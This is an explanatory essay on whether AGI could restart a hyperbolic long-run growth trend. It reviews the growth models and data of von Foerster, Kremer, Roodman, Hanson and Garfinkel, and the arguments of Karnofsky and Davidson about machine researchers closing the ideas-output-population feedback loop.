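# Does AGI complete a long-run hyperbolic growth trend, and how does automating research affect it?

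## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services that people produce. Economists track it worldwide with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in under 25 years. Growth this fast is new. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) cites estimates that the growth rate first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The growth rate therefore took more than six thousand years to rise tenfold, and then about five hundred years to rise tenfold again.

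A quantity grows hyperbolically when its growth rate rises with its size. World output seems to have grown this way for most of recorded history, until the acceleration ended in the twentieth century. Some forecasters hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would restart the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define AGI as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Of these tasks, research matters most to the forecasters' argument.

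### The argument in four steps

1. Growth sped up for thousands of years as the world economy became larger.
2. It sped up because of a feedback loop: more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output supported more people.
3. The loop broke with the demographic transition, the change after which richer societies have fewer children, not more.
4. AGI would close the loop again, because output can buy machine researchers.

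Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Estimates of ancient populations and incomes can show whether growth accelerated but not why, since many different causes could produce the same curve. The feedback loop is a causal claim, so it needs some evidence that larger populations innovated more. The account of the break depends on birth rates and growth rates changing in the right order. No economy has yet run on machine researchers, so the claim about AGI rests on growth theory and on measurements of how much progress additional research brings.

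Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives the best-known popular statement of the argument in *The Duplicator*. He writes the loop as "more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas". In his account, the loop ran until the demographic transition, and growth accelerated. Since then, extra output has produced richer people instead of more people, and growth has been roughly constant. He then imagines a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that makes instant copies of adults at some cost per copy. With this machine, extra output could again produce more people, and growth would accelerate again.

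Karnofsky's toy example shows how much depends on that link. An economy of 100 people produces 100 units of output a year. Making one more copy of a person takes 10 units of output, and 100 people have enough new ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. Within a limited number of years, the totals are too large for his spreadsheet to compute. When he lets the population grow at a fixed percentage instead, the same spreadsheet can compute about a thousand years of growth. The copying machine stands in for technologies he considers achievable, and in *This Can't Go On* he names advanced AI as one of them.

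Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a blog post by Scott Alexander, makes the same point in terms of money. Industrial societies replaced some of the missing population growth with machines, but machines like tractors cannot invent anything. AI might offer a way to "convert money into researchers". In the comments, Alexander adds that software that makes each scientist more productive is not enough to sustain the feedback loop. If one AI system doubles a scientist's progress, a second copy will not triple it. Research has to keep speeding up as spending on it rises.

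*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the link in terms of computing power. In its model, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI more capable still. The model can describe a whole economy or, with revenue in place of output, a single AI company. Whether the process keeps accelerating on its own depends on the combined strength of several such feedback loops.

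These statements are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected sources would be. Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy and thanks Karnofsky for prompting it, and Karnofsky relies on a historical curve from another Open Philanthropy report, by the economist David Roodman. At least one of the statements is also tentative. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100, which he defines as GWP growth above 30% a year, is plausible but far from certain.

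### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant rate. An economy that grows by 1% a year doubles about every 69 years, however large it becomes. If the growth rate is instead proportional to size, an economy that grows by 1% a year at size 1 grows by 2% at size 2 and 4% at size 4, so it soon becomes larger than one that started at the same size and kept growing by 1%.

| Size | Growth rate if proportional to size | Year it reaches this size | Year an economy growing at a constant 1% reaches it |
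|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 50 | 69 |
| 4 | 4% | 75 | 139 |
| 8 | 8% | 87.5 | 208 |
| 16 | 16% | 93.75 | 277 |

The first doubling takes 50 years, rather than the 69 it would take at a constant 1%, because the growth rate rises from 1% to 2% over that time. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the next two take 25 and 12.5 years. Together, the infinitely many doublings take 100 years, so the curve goes to infinity at year 100.

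Growth need not be exactly proportional to size for this to happen. Roodman, commenting on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, gives a general equation:

g = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, g is its growth rate, s is a constant that sets the pace and B is the growth exponent. If B is 0, size doesn't affect the growth rate, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the equation gives the case in the table. For any B above 0, each doubling takes 2^−B times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. An economy that starts at size 1 reaches infinity after 1/(B × s) years. If s is 1% and B is 0.5, the first three doublings take about 59, 41 and 29 years, and the economy reaches infinity at year 200, compared with year 100 when B is 1.

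Some writers reserve "hyperbolic" for B = 1, which has caused confusion. Roodman objected that Garfinkel's paper mostly tested whether B equals 1, while runaway growth depends only on whether B is above 0. Roodman's own estimate of B for GWP since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55. Evidence that the growth rate was never proportional to the size of the economy would therefore not refute the hyperbolic account. Below, hyperbolic growth means growth with any B above 0.

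Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of size. Each doubling then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it, and the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. That series has no finite sum, so size remains finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that also grows faster than exponentially but stays finite, in which machines build more machines and also improve at a steady rate. If the machines did not improve, their numbers would grow exponentially. Such growth might well exceed 30% a year, and so count as explosive in Davidson's sense, without being hyperbolic.

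### Why the infinite value is not a forecast

Ord doubts that anyone who works with hyperbolic growth models believes output will become infinite. They expect the model to stop matching reality before then, as happens with exponential models too. An exponential curve may describe a population of bacteria well for many generations, until food runs short. Karnofsky calculates that even at a steady 2% a year, economic output in 8,200 years would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present level, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

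Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, traces part of the problem to his equations, which treat innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly. Real inventions come in discrete steps, and people take time to adopt them. A model with such delays produces very large numbers but never an infinite one. Natural resources may matter more. When Roodman adds a stock of resources that production uses up, his simulated economy takes off and then collapses.

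The year in which the curve reaches infinity is best read as a date by which the model must have failed. Its predictions for earlier years can still be worth testing. In the worked example, the growth rate passes 30% a year shortly before year 97, when the economy is 30 times its original size. The arithmetic cannot show whether the curve still describes a real economy at that point, and that question remains open.

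### Ideas, people and machines

The feedback loop relies on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves it free for everyone else. Physical things are generally rival, so two farmers usually can't use the same plot of land or drill bit at once. Roodman borrows Thomas Jefferson's comparison of an idea to a candle, which can light another without dimming. If someone in one village works out a better way to rotate crops, every village can adopt it, and the effort of working it out does not rise with the number of villages.

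This leads to the scale effect, in which more people, or more researchers, tend to produce more ideas and so raise everyone's productivity. Ten times as many farmers need ten times as much land, but they are also more likely to discover the new crop rotation, and all of them benefit when one does. The effect can weaken if ideas become harder to find. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that a growing population speeds up progress only if it grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next idea.

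The remaining term is accumulable input, which means an input that an economy can buy or produce more of when its output is higher. Machines are accumulable, and land mostly is not. Roodman gives an example in which every input is accumulable. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and it produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills creates a second copy of the economy, which doubles output, and doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. In the next generation the economy can invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at one unit, the same investment rule would have given outputs of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth.

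Davidson argues that labour, capital and technology were all accumulable for most of the past 10,000 years. Labour was accumulable because more food supported more people, and until about 1800 growth in GWP was mostly growth in population. When birth rates fell, labour was no longer accumulable, and the feedback through capital and technology was too weak to keep growth accelerating. AGI would provide an accumulable equivalent to labour, since an economy that can afford more chips and power stations can run more machine workers. These machines would have to be able to replace human workers in most jobs, including scientific research and starting businesses, which is the standard Davidson sets in a short post for Open Philanthropy. They would also have to be cheap enough to buy in large numbers, which does not follow from the definition of AGI.

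### Three questions that are often merged

Karnofsky returned to the question of whether past growth was hyperbolic in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. He called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit and said he was far from confident. The main rival account divides history into a few phases, each with its own pace of growth.

Whether AGI would make growth accelerate depends on how an economy with machine workers behaves. Karnofsky argues that the theoretical case for acceleration would stand even if past growth was not hyperbolic, though he would then hold his overall conclusion with somewhat less confidence. He is right that the theoretical case can hold without the historical one, because economists can put machine workers into models they built to explain the steady growth of the past century. But a feedback loop that runs on computers could fail to produce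 hyperbolic growth, even if one that ran on farmers and simple tools did so for millennia, because the remaining discoveries may be much harder to make. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone might speed up growth or might leave the growth rate bounded, depending on how research works.

If AGI closed the loop, acceleration would start when engineers built AGI, and records of ancient harvests and populations don't show when that will be. Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity around 2047, and Karnofsky uses it to suggest that a return to the old acceleration would loosely imply infinite output within the next century. But the curve doesn't include a break, although the loop that is supposed to explain it has been broken for generations. The pace after AGI would also be new, because extra food took about twenty years to produce an adult with ideas, whereas a company can start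 another copy of a program as soon as it has the chips to run it.

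## Curves fitted to population and output since prehistory

The evidence that growth accelerated as the world economy became larger comes from a few statistical fits to estimates of past population and output. The earliest fits were curves of population or output against time. Later work tested directly whether growth was faster when population or output was larger, and the most detailed model also allows for chance events such as epidemics and wars.

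### The doomsday formula

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They started from the question of why a population's size should affect its growth rate at all. If people had no effect on one another, two towns that each grew by 1% a year would also grow by 1% when counted together. But people compete for food, which slows growth, and they copy one another's innovations, which speeds it up. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, shows that their equation is the one given earlier, g = s × y^B. Solving it gives size as a function of time:

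y = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)

Here t is the year and T is the year in which the curve reaches infinity. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this curve to estimates of world population over about 2,000 years. Their result was roughly:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent 0.99 is 1/B, so B is about 1.01, and the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left until late 2026 halves. For 1960 the formula gives 2.8 billion people, close to the actual 3 billion. For 2019 it gives about 23 billion, but the actual figure was 7.6 billion. The United Nations projects about 8.3 billion for 2026. The formula began to fail soon after publication, because population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

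The choice of a Friday the 13th seems to have been a joke. Roodman suspects that the date, T, was chosen first, somewhat informally, and that the rest of the formula was then fitted by ordinary regression, which is easy once T is fixed. If so, the regression could not show how uncertain the date was.

A simpler version of the method sets B to exactly 1. One divided by the size of the economy then falls along a straight line over time, and the economy becomes infinite when the line reaches zero. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) fits such a line to estimates of world output:

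1/GDP = 0.01716 − 0.000008671 × t

GDP is in billions of dollars. According to the paper, output followed this line until the early 1900s. If extended, the line reaches zero in 1979, which would mean infinite output that year.

A close match between a curve of this kind and the data is fairly weak evidence for the curve. Population and output mostly rose, so many curves that start low and turn upward late will pass near most of the points. The way researchers draw the charts also makes the match look closer. Roodman measures time backwards from 2047 on a logarithmic scale, which gives the last century before that date as much space as several earlier centuries. On his chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small ripples.

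### Growth rates against population

The economist Michael Kremer used a more direct method in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He compiled world population estimates from one million BCE to 1990, calculated the yearly growth rate between each pair of neighbouring dates, and estimated how that rate depended on the population at the start of the interval. He mostly used population alone because he assumed that income per person stayed near subsistence, so that more output meant more people.

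Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, for the data up to 1960, and at 1.03 in another regression. In both cases the growth rate rose at least in proportion to population, much as in von Foerster's formula. This result is harder to get by accident than a rising population, which can grow for thousands of years without its growth rate increasing.

The relationship has large exceptions. Population grew by about 0.12% a year between 1000 BCE and 1 CE, but by only 0.05% a year over the next thousand years, even though there were more people. The exception since the 1960s is much larger. World population doubled between 1968 and 2013, from 3.5 to 7.1 billion. If growth had stayed proportional to population, the growth rate would have doubled to more than 4% a year. Instead, it fell to about 1.2% because birth rates declined in most of the world.

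Kremer also had a test that does not depend on a single worldwide series. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several land masses off from one another, including Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania. Larger land masses could support more people, so if more people produce more ideas, technology there should have advanced faster. By the time European ships reconnected these places, their technology ranked in order of size, with Afro-Eurasia the most advanced, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

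This is better evidence for the scale effect than a curve is, because it compares places at the same date. Something that only changed over time, such as the climate, would not produce the ranking. But there are only five cases, and the land masses differed in other ways, including which plants and animals people could domesticate. There is also little hope of repeating Kremer's growth regression for each region. Roodman considered fitting his own model to separate regions before 1500 but decided the data were too thin. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that a Eurasian series gives nearly the same answer as the global one, and the standard source has only seven dates for the Americas before European contact.

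Roodman's main objection to Kremer's regression is that it adds a single random error to the growth rate of each interval, whether the interval lasts ten years or five thousand. This leaves out the way shocks compound within an interval. If a plague strikes early in a 500-year interval, for example, the smaller population that survives grows more slowly for the rest of it. To test how much this matters, Roodman simulated histories in which the true B was 0.552. Estimates from a regression like Kremer's were on average only 0.019 too high, but their standard deviation was 0.136, compared with 0.05 for Roodman's own method.

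Roodman applies his method to world population since 10,000 BCE and estimates B at 0.56, about half of Kremer's figure. The simulations suggest that the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Roodman's series also starts much later than Kremer's and includes more of the fall in birth rates. A hundredfold rise in population multiplies the growth rate by 100 if B is 1, but by only about 13 if B is 0.56.

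### Where the ancient figures come from

Most long-run studies use the same few sources. For world population between 10,000 BCE and 1400 CE, Roodman relies on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer also used. Scholars base such figures on the censuses of ancient China and Rome, and on how many people a given kind of farming can feed per square kilometre. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that some of their figures were guesses.

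Estimates of past world population rarely disagree by more than 30%, but researchers have copied and adjusted one another's numbers for decades, so this agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are accurate. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, puts the uncertainty at 100% in either direction for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE and 25% for 1700. Roodman's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 5 million in 5000 BCE. With errors of that size, we can't tell whether the population grew at all in those five thousand years.

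Figures for earlier dates are weaker still. They come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, who suggested 125,000 people in one million BCE and one million in 300,000 BCE. The economist Robin Hanson called these "forty year old speculations" and preferred a later paper's estimate of half a million people between one million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman found what looks like an arithmetic error in that estimate, because the paper's population density and land area multiply to 9.65 million people. He kept Deevey's numbers because nobody had clearly improved on them.

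For output, nearly everyone relies on the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for many later dates. In 1998, J. Bradford De Long extended the series back to one million BCE. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, an extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he used this relationship to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population growth. Roodman doubts this method because the relationship comes from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, in which extra output leads to extra people and incomes stay near subsistence. The method also gave a rise in income from $404 to $494 between 1 and 1000 CE, whereas Maddison's estimates show a slight fall.

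Roodman's simpler solution is to set income per person at $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and all earlier dates. This is Maddison's figure for subsistence, in 1990 dollars. GWP in 10,000 BCE is therefore 4 million people times $400, or $1.6 billion. He fills the gaps between 10,000 BCE and Maddison's figure for 1 CE, and between Maddison's later figures up to 1500, by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. Of the 21 dates before 1500 in his main series, only 1 CE and 1000 CE use Maddison's income estimates for those years.

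Early GWP is therefore almost entirely a population series in different units. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, population in Roodman's data grows 42-fold, while income per person rises by 17%, from $400 to $467. Measured in logarithms, population accounts for about 96% of GWP growth over that period, and about 91% of it up to 1820. So when GWP and population give nearly the same B, neither result confirms the other. The assumption about income also makes world income per person fall between 1300 and 1400 in Roodman's series, because population fell. But historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, because fewer people shared the same land.

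### GWP as a random path

Roodman wanted a model in which accidents could change later history. If someone had invented the wheel a thousand years earlier, the economy would have been larger from then on, and a larger economy would have grown faster. The model also had to work with data points thousands of years apart at the start of the series and ten years apart at the end. And he hoped that adding chance would make infinite output a possibility rather than a certainty.

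In simplified form, the model is:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The new term δ is a constant rate of loss or gain that does not depend on size, such as the loss of knowledge when people forget a skill. The full version describes how GWP, written as Y, changes over a very short time dt:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The part in brackets is the average change. The rest is the random change, where dW is a tiny random step up or down and σ sets the size of the shocks. Models of share prices have the same structure.

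Roodman chose the square-root expression because it makes the model solvable. The variable X = Y^(−B) follows a random process that the mathematician William Feller analysed in 1951, and an exact formula gives the probability of each later value of X given its present value. When X reaches zero, Y is infinite, so the formula also gives the chance that output explodes by a certain date. With this expression, however, B controls both how quickly growth accelerates and how quickly the shocks become larger. Roodman warns that the model may therefore overstate or understate how random economic history has been.

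He estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood, using a computer to find the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole sequence of recorded GWP most probable. For each date, the formula gives the probability of the recorded GWP, given GWP at the previous date. Each ancient figure counts about a third as much as a modern one because the ancient figures are very uncertain.

His preferred version starts in 10,000 BCE, after language had developed, and uses figures for every tenth year after 1950, plus 2019. Yearly figures would include short-lived booms and recessions, which would make the long-run tendency to accelerate look weaker than it is. This version gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by a little under half. The estimate is far from 0, and a formal test rejects exponential growth. It is also far from 1, so a growth rate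 strictly proportional to GWP fits poorly. The loss rate δ is too close to zero to measure.

The table compares the recorded growth of GWP in each period with the average growth rate that the fitted equation gives for the level of GWP at the start of that period. The equation's rate would rise during the longer periods.

| Period | Recorded growth per year | Equation's rate at the start |
|---|---|---|
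| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.016% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 0.32% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 1970–2000 | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 4.9% |

The equation captures the main fact that growth is hundreds of times faster now than in the Stone Age, but the growth rates it gives are often wrong by a factor of two or more. By 2019 it gives an average rate of about 7% a year, while recorded growth in the 2010s was about 3.6%.

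### The date and how firm it is

Starting from gross world product in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. Even with chance included in the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes the equation is right. The forecast is far more likely to fail because growth follows some other rule than because of chance.

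Roodman reports several alternative versions:

| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Start in one million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Start in one million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Ancient GWP much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Ancient GWP much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
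| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

B is above 0 in every version. Changing the oldest figures by a factor of almost three moves the date by only three or four years, so errors in the ancient data matter little, at least if they all point in the same direction. The choice between yearly and ten-yearly figures matters much more.

The predicted date also depends on where the series ends. With data up to 2000, the median date for the explosion is 2031. Adding the years to 2019 moves it to 2047, because growth over those years was slower than the model predicted. De Long's series gives a date that has already passed.

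The version of the paper that Roodman posted in May 2026 is still dated June 2020 on its title page, and its series still ends in 2019, so it does not test the forecast against newer data. The median date and the overall fit are the same as in the earlier drafts. One minor figure differs from his 2020 blog post, which put the chance that a history starting in 10,000 BCE never explodes at 1 in 100 million. The paper puts it at about 1.6 in 10 billion.

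### How well the model fits

Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from the starting point in 10,000 BCE. At most dates, actual GWP lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated values. The simulated histories vary enormously, so this match is looser than it sounds. In a sample of twenty, one explodes by 3000 BCE and some have still not exploded by 5000 CE.

A stricter test is whether each value was likely given the one before. Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and then simulated the next 120 years. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated values. He repeated the exercise for later dates, adding the new data each time, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The four values since 1990 were all low. A correct model should produce an unusual value from time to time, but not long runs of high values followed by long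 runs of low ones, and a statistical test for such runs counts against the model (p = 0.007). Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than earlier history implied, which is one reason some economists prefer a series of jumps to a single curve.

The size of the random shocks is another weakness. At the 2019 level of GWP, the fitted shocks have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year, but growth in Roodman's yearly data since 1950 has stayed between −1% and 8%. With shocks this large, the model can fit decades of slow growth as chance, when the slow growth may be a sign that the acceleration has stopped.

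The model does worse when it covers all of human prehistory. Fitted to all the data since one million BCE, it gives a 98% chance that a population starting at that date never takes off. Growth took off in only one of the 99 histories Roodman simulated. He suggests that humanity may have been very lucky, and that only the descendants of a lucky species are around to study the question. His simpler explanation is that the model leaves out too much. Because it has a single variable, it cannot show population adjusting until income returns to subsistence, which probably kept real populations more stable than his simulated ones. It also uses the same parameters for the periods before and after people had language.

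Other data series give quite different dates. For population, the median year is 2175. For GWP per person it is 2028, with a B of 1.7, but that version fits badly. When simulated from 10,000 BCE, it typically reaches infinite income before 6600 BCE.

### Explosion and collapse

Roodman does not present 2047 as his forecast. He calls his method an outside view, meaning that it predicts from how often something has happened in the past rather than from the details of the present case. A forecast based on those details would have world growth settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up with richer ones. Roodman thinks the long-run record should make people less confident in that forecast, but he does not think the record should replace it.

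He also built a model with several inputs, to see what kind of economy might lie behind the curve. Output depends on technology (A), capital (K), population (P), skills (H) and natural resources (R):

output = A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3 × R^0.1

In Roodman's model, the economy puts a fixed share of output into technology, capital, population and skills each year, and part of each wears out. In the basic version, resources stay constant. Roodman simulated this economy twice, changing only the starting level of technology, capital and skills from 0.03117 to 0.03107, a difference of about 0.3%. In the first run, growth is very slow until it explodes around 1800. In the second, losses outweigh investment and the economy never takes off.

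He then let resources change. They grow by 0.1% a year on their own, since sunlight keeps renewing the biosphere, but production uses them up. At first the extra resources help, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier. Once output is growing very fast, it uses up resources much faster than nature replaces them. Output then collapses to almost nothing, because the equation multiplies all the inputs together and no amount of technology or capital can make up for resources that have fallen to zero.

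Roodman chose the rates of renewal and depletion for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so the simulation cannot show how likely a collapse is. The people in it also keep investing the same shares of output as resources run out, and they do not switch to cleaner energy or use less. But in the simulation, depletion does little damage until output is already growing very fast, so we cannot tell from a long record of accelerating growth whether an explosion or a collapse would come next.

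## One accelerating curve or a series of jumps

Roodman's curve underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it since 1990. A rival description treats such departures from a smooth curve as the main pattern in the record. It holds that the growth rate stayed roughly steady for very long periods and rose only in a few transitions, when people took up farming and later industry. On this view, a larger economy did not grow faster unless it had also changed in kind, as from farming to industry.

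### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson turned this description into a mathematical model. He took De Long's series for world output, replaced the oldest population figures, and looked for a few periods of exponential growth, which he called modes.

In the simplest version, world output is a sum of parts that each grow at a constant rate. Suppose an old economy doubles every 900 years and a new one inside it doubles every 15 years. When the new economy makes up 1% of output, the total grows by about 0.12% a year. About fifty years later, its share is 10% and the total grows by 0.5% a year. After another fifty years, its share is half and the total grows by 2.4% a year, twenty times the rate a century earlier, although neither part has sped up.

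Hanson needed four parts to match the data. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious counterpart in history and seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He therefore tried a second version, in which each transition can be sharp or gradual:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a controls the transition. If a is 1, the formula is the plain sum. With a larger a, growth switches more abruptly to the new rate, and with a close to 0 it changes very slowly. Economists call this form a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Hanson's draft of May 2000 has these estimates:

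| Version | Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.7 |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
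| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Both versions have an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola Hanson could fit, which reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison overstates the advantage of the modes, because each version has eight numbers that Hanson could adjust, while a simple hyperbola has at most three.

In the CES version, a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson attributes this difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. But a value as low as 0.094 means the growth rate takes about 430 years, from around 1800 to 2230, to go from 10% to 90% of the way between the farming rate and the industrial rate. Over any one century in that period, the modelled jump looks much like smooth acceleration.

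The CES version also overestimates recent growth. In 2020, at the middle of the transition, growth should be halfway between the two rates, or about 5.5% a year. Recorded growth in the 2010s was about 3.6%.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data that ended in 1900. The sum version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, compared with the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the start of industrial dominance to 2060. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the model estimates speeds more reliably than dates.

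There is very little evidence for a steady hunting mode. Hanson's series has only two population figures from before 10,000 BCE: ten thousand people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error in the second figure, and his corrected figure would put more people on Earth in 750,000 BCE than in 10,000 BCE. Hanson grants in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the data for foragers and early farmers are poor.

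### What Hanson inferred about the next mode

Hanson asked what would happen if a future transition resembled the past ones. In the CES version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry grows about 140 times as fast as farming. He also counted an older mode, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hunting grew about 150 times as fast as those brains did. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these three ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

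The narrow range depends on the choice of model. In the sum version, the same method gives doubling times from 18 days to four years, because the step from the unnamed mode to industry was much smaller.

The estimated dates of the next transition vary even more. Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode had. In the CES version, the doubling counts for hunting and farming give 1976 or 1996, both past when he wrote. Brain growth lasted about 16 doublings, which gives 2072. He then counted only the doublings of the industrial part and got 2067, 2075 and 2120. The sum version gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

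In his final abstract, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days. The evidence is weak because two economic transitions and the growth of animal brains are a very small sample, and nothing in the model explains why the modes should have similar lengths or speed-up factors.

### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) tested whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial era. What he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis is the claim that, from at least the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. His alternative was a single change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He found very little support for the hypothesis and thought the alternative was at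 least as consistent with the evidence.

Garfinkel's main objection was to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He described many of the early figures as close to armchair guesses.

He also ran regressions like Kremer's on population since 10,000 BCE, beginning with the earliest dates and adding later ones in turn. The results show which data produce a B above 0:

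| How Garfinkel treated the data | Result |
|---|---|
| Every interval counts equally | B is not clearly above 0 until the data reach about 1750, but is clearly below 1 |
| Longer intervals count for more | B is clearly above 0 for most end dates, but still below 1 |
| Longer intervals count for more, without 10,000–5000 BCE | B is not clearly above 0 until about the Industrial Revolution |

When the data end in 1750 and each interval is weighted by its length, the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE gets more than two fifths of the total weight. So the evidence for acceleration before the industrial era comes mostly from that one interval, and its population figures are very uncertain.

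A regression on data that include the industrial era is almost guaranteed to give a positive B. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows by a steady 2% a year. All the slow growth happened when the population was small and all the fast growth when it was larger, so the regression gives a positive B, even though the growth rate changed only once, for a reason other than population size.

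Garfinkel looked for better evidence in archaeology. Researchers estimate past populations in regions such as China by counting remains, including bones and charcoal, dated to each period. Many of their graphs have a short, steep rise, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. The population then often levels off or falls. This pattern looks more like a jump than a long acceleration, but Garfinkel judged it from published graphs without doing his own statistical analysis. He thought there was about a one in three chance that such data are useless for this question.

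### Roodman's reply and Garfinkel's answer

Garfinkel accepted Roodman's objection that B only has to be above 0. He had started by testing whether B was 1, then changed only parts of the paper, and he agreed that the mixture could mislead readers. He also said that if we had accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700, he would count them as consistent with the hypothesis only if the estimate of B was not significantly below 0.5.

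The existing data cannot settle the question by that standard. For data ending in 1700, Garfinkel's estimate of B had a confidence range of about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes exponential growth but excludes Kremer's values of 1 or more and, narrowly, Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel also treated random shocks more simply than Roodman did, and he acknowledged that a better treatment might change the result. His regressions are therefore strong evidence against strict proportionality but weak evidence against hyperbolic growth in general.

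Garfinkel and Roodman also had different aims. Garfinkel was mainly testing Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, that growing populations produced it by having more ideas. The acceleration of growth in recent centuries is undisputed, so testing that explanation requires earlier data. Roodman was mainly extrapolating, so he had no reason to discard the recent centuries, which are the best measured.

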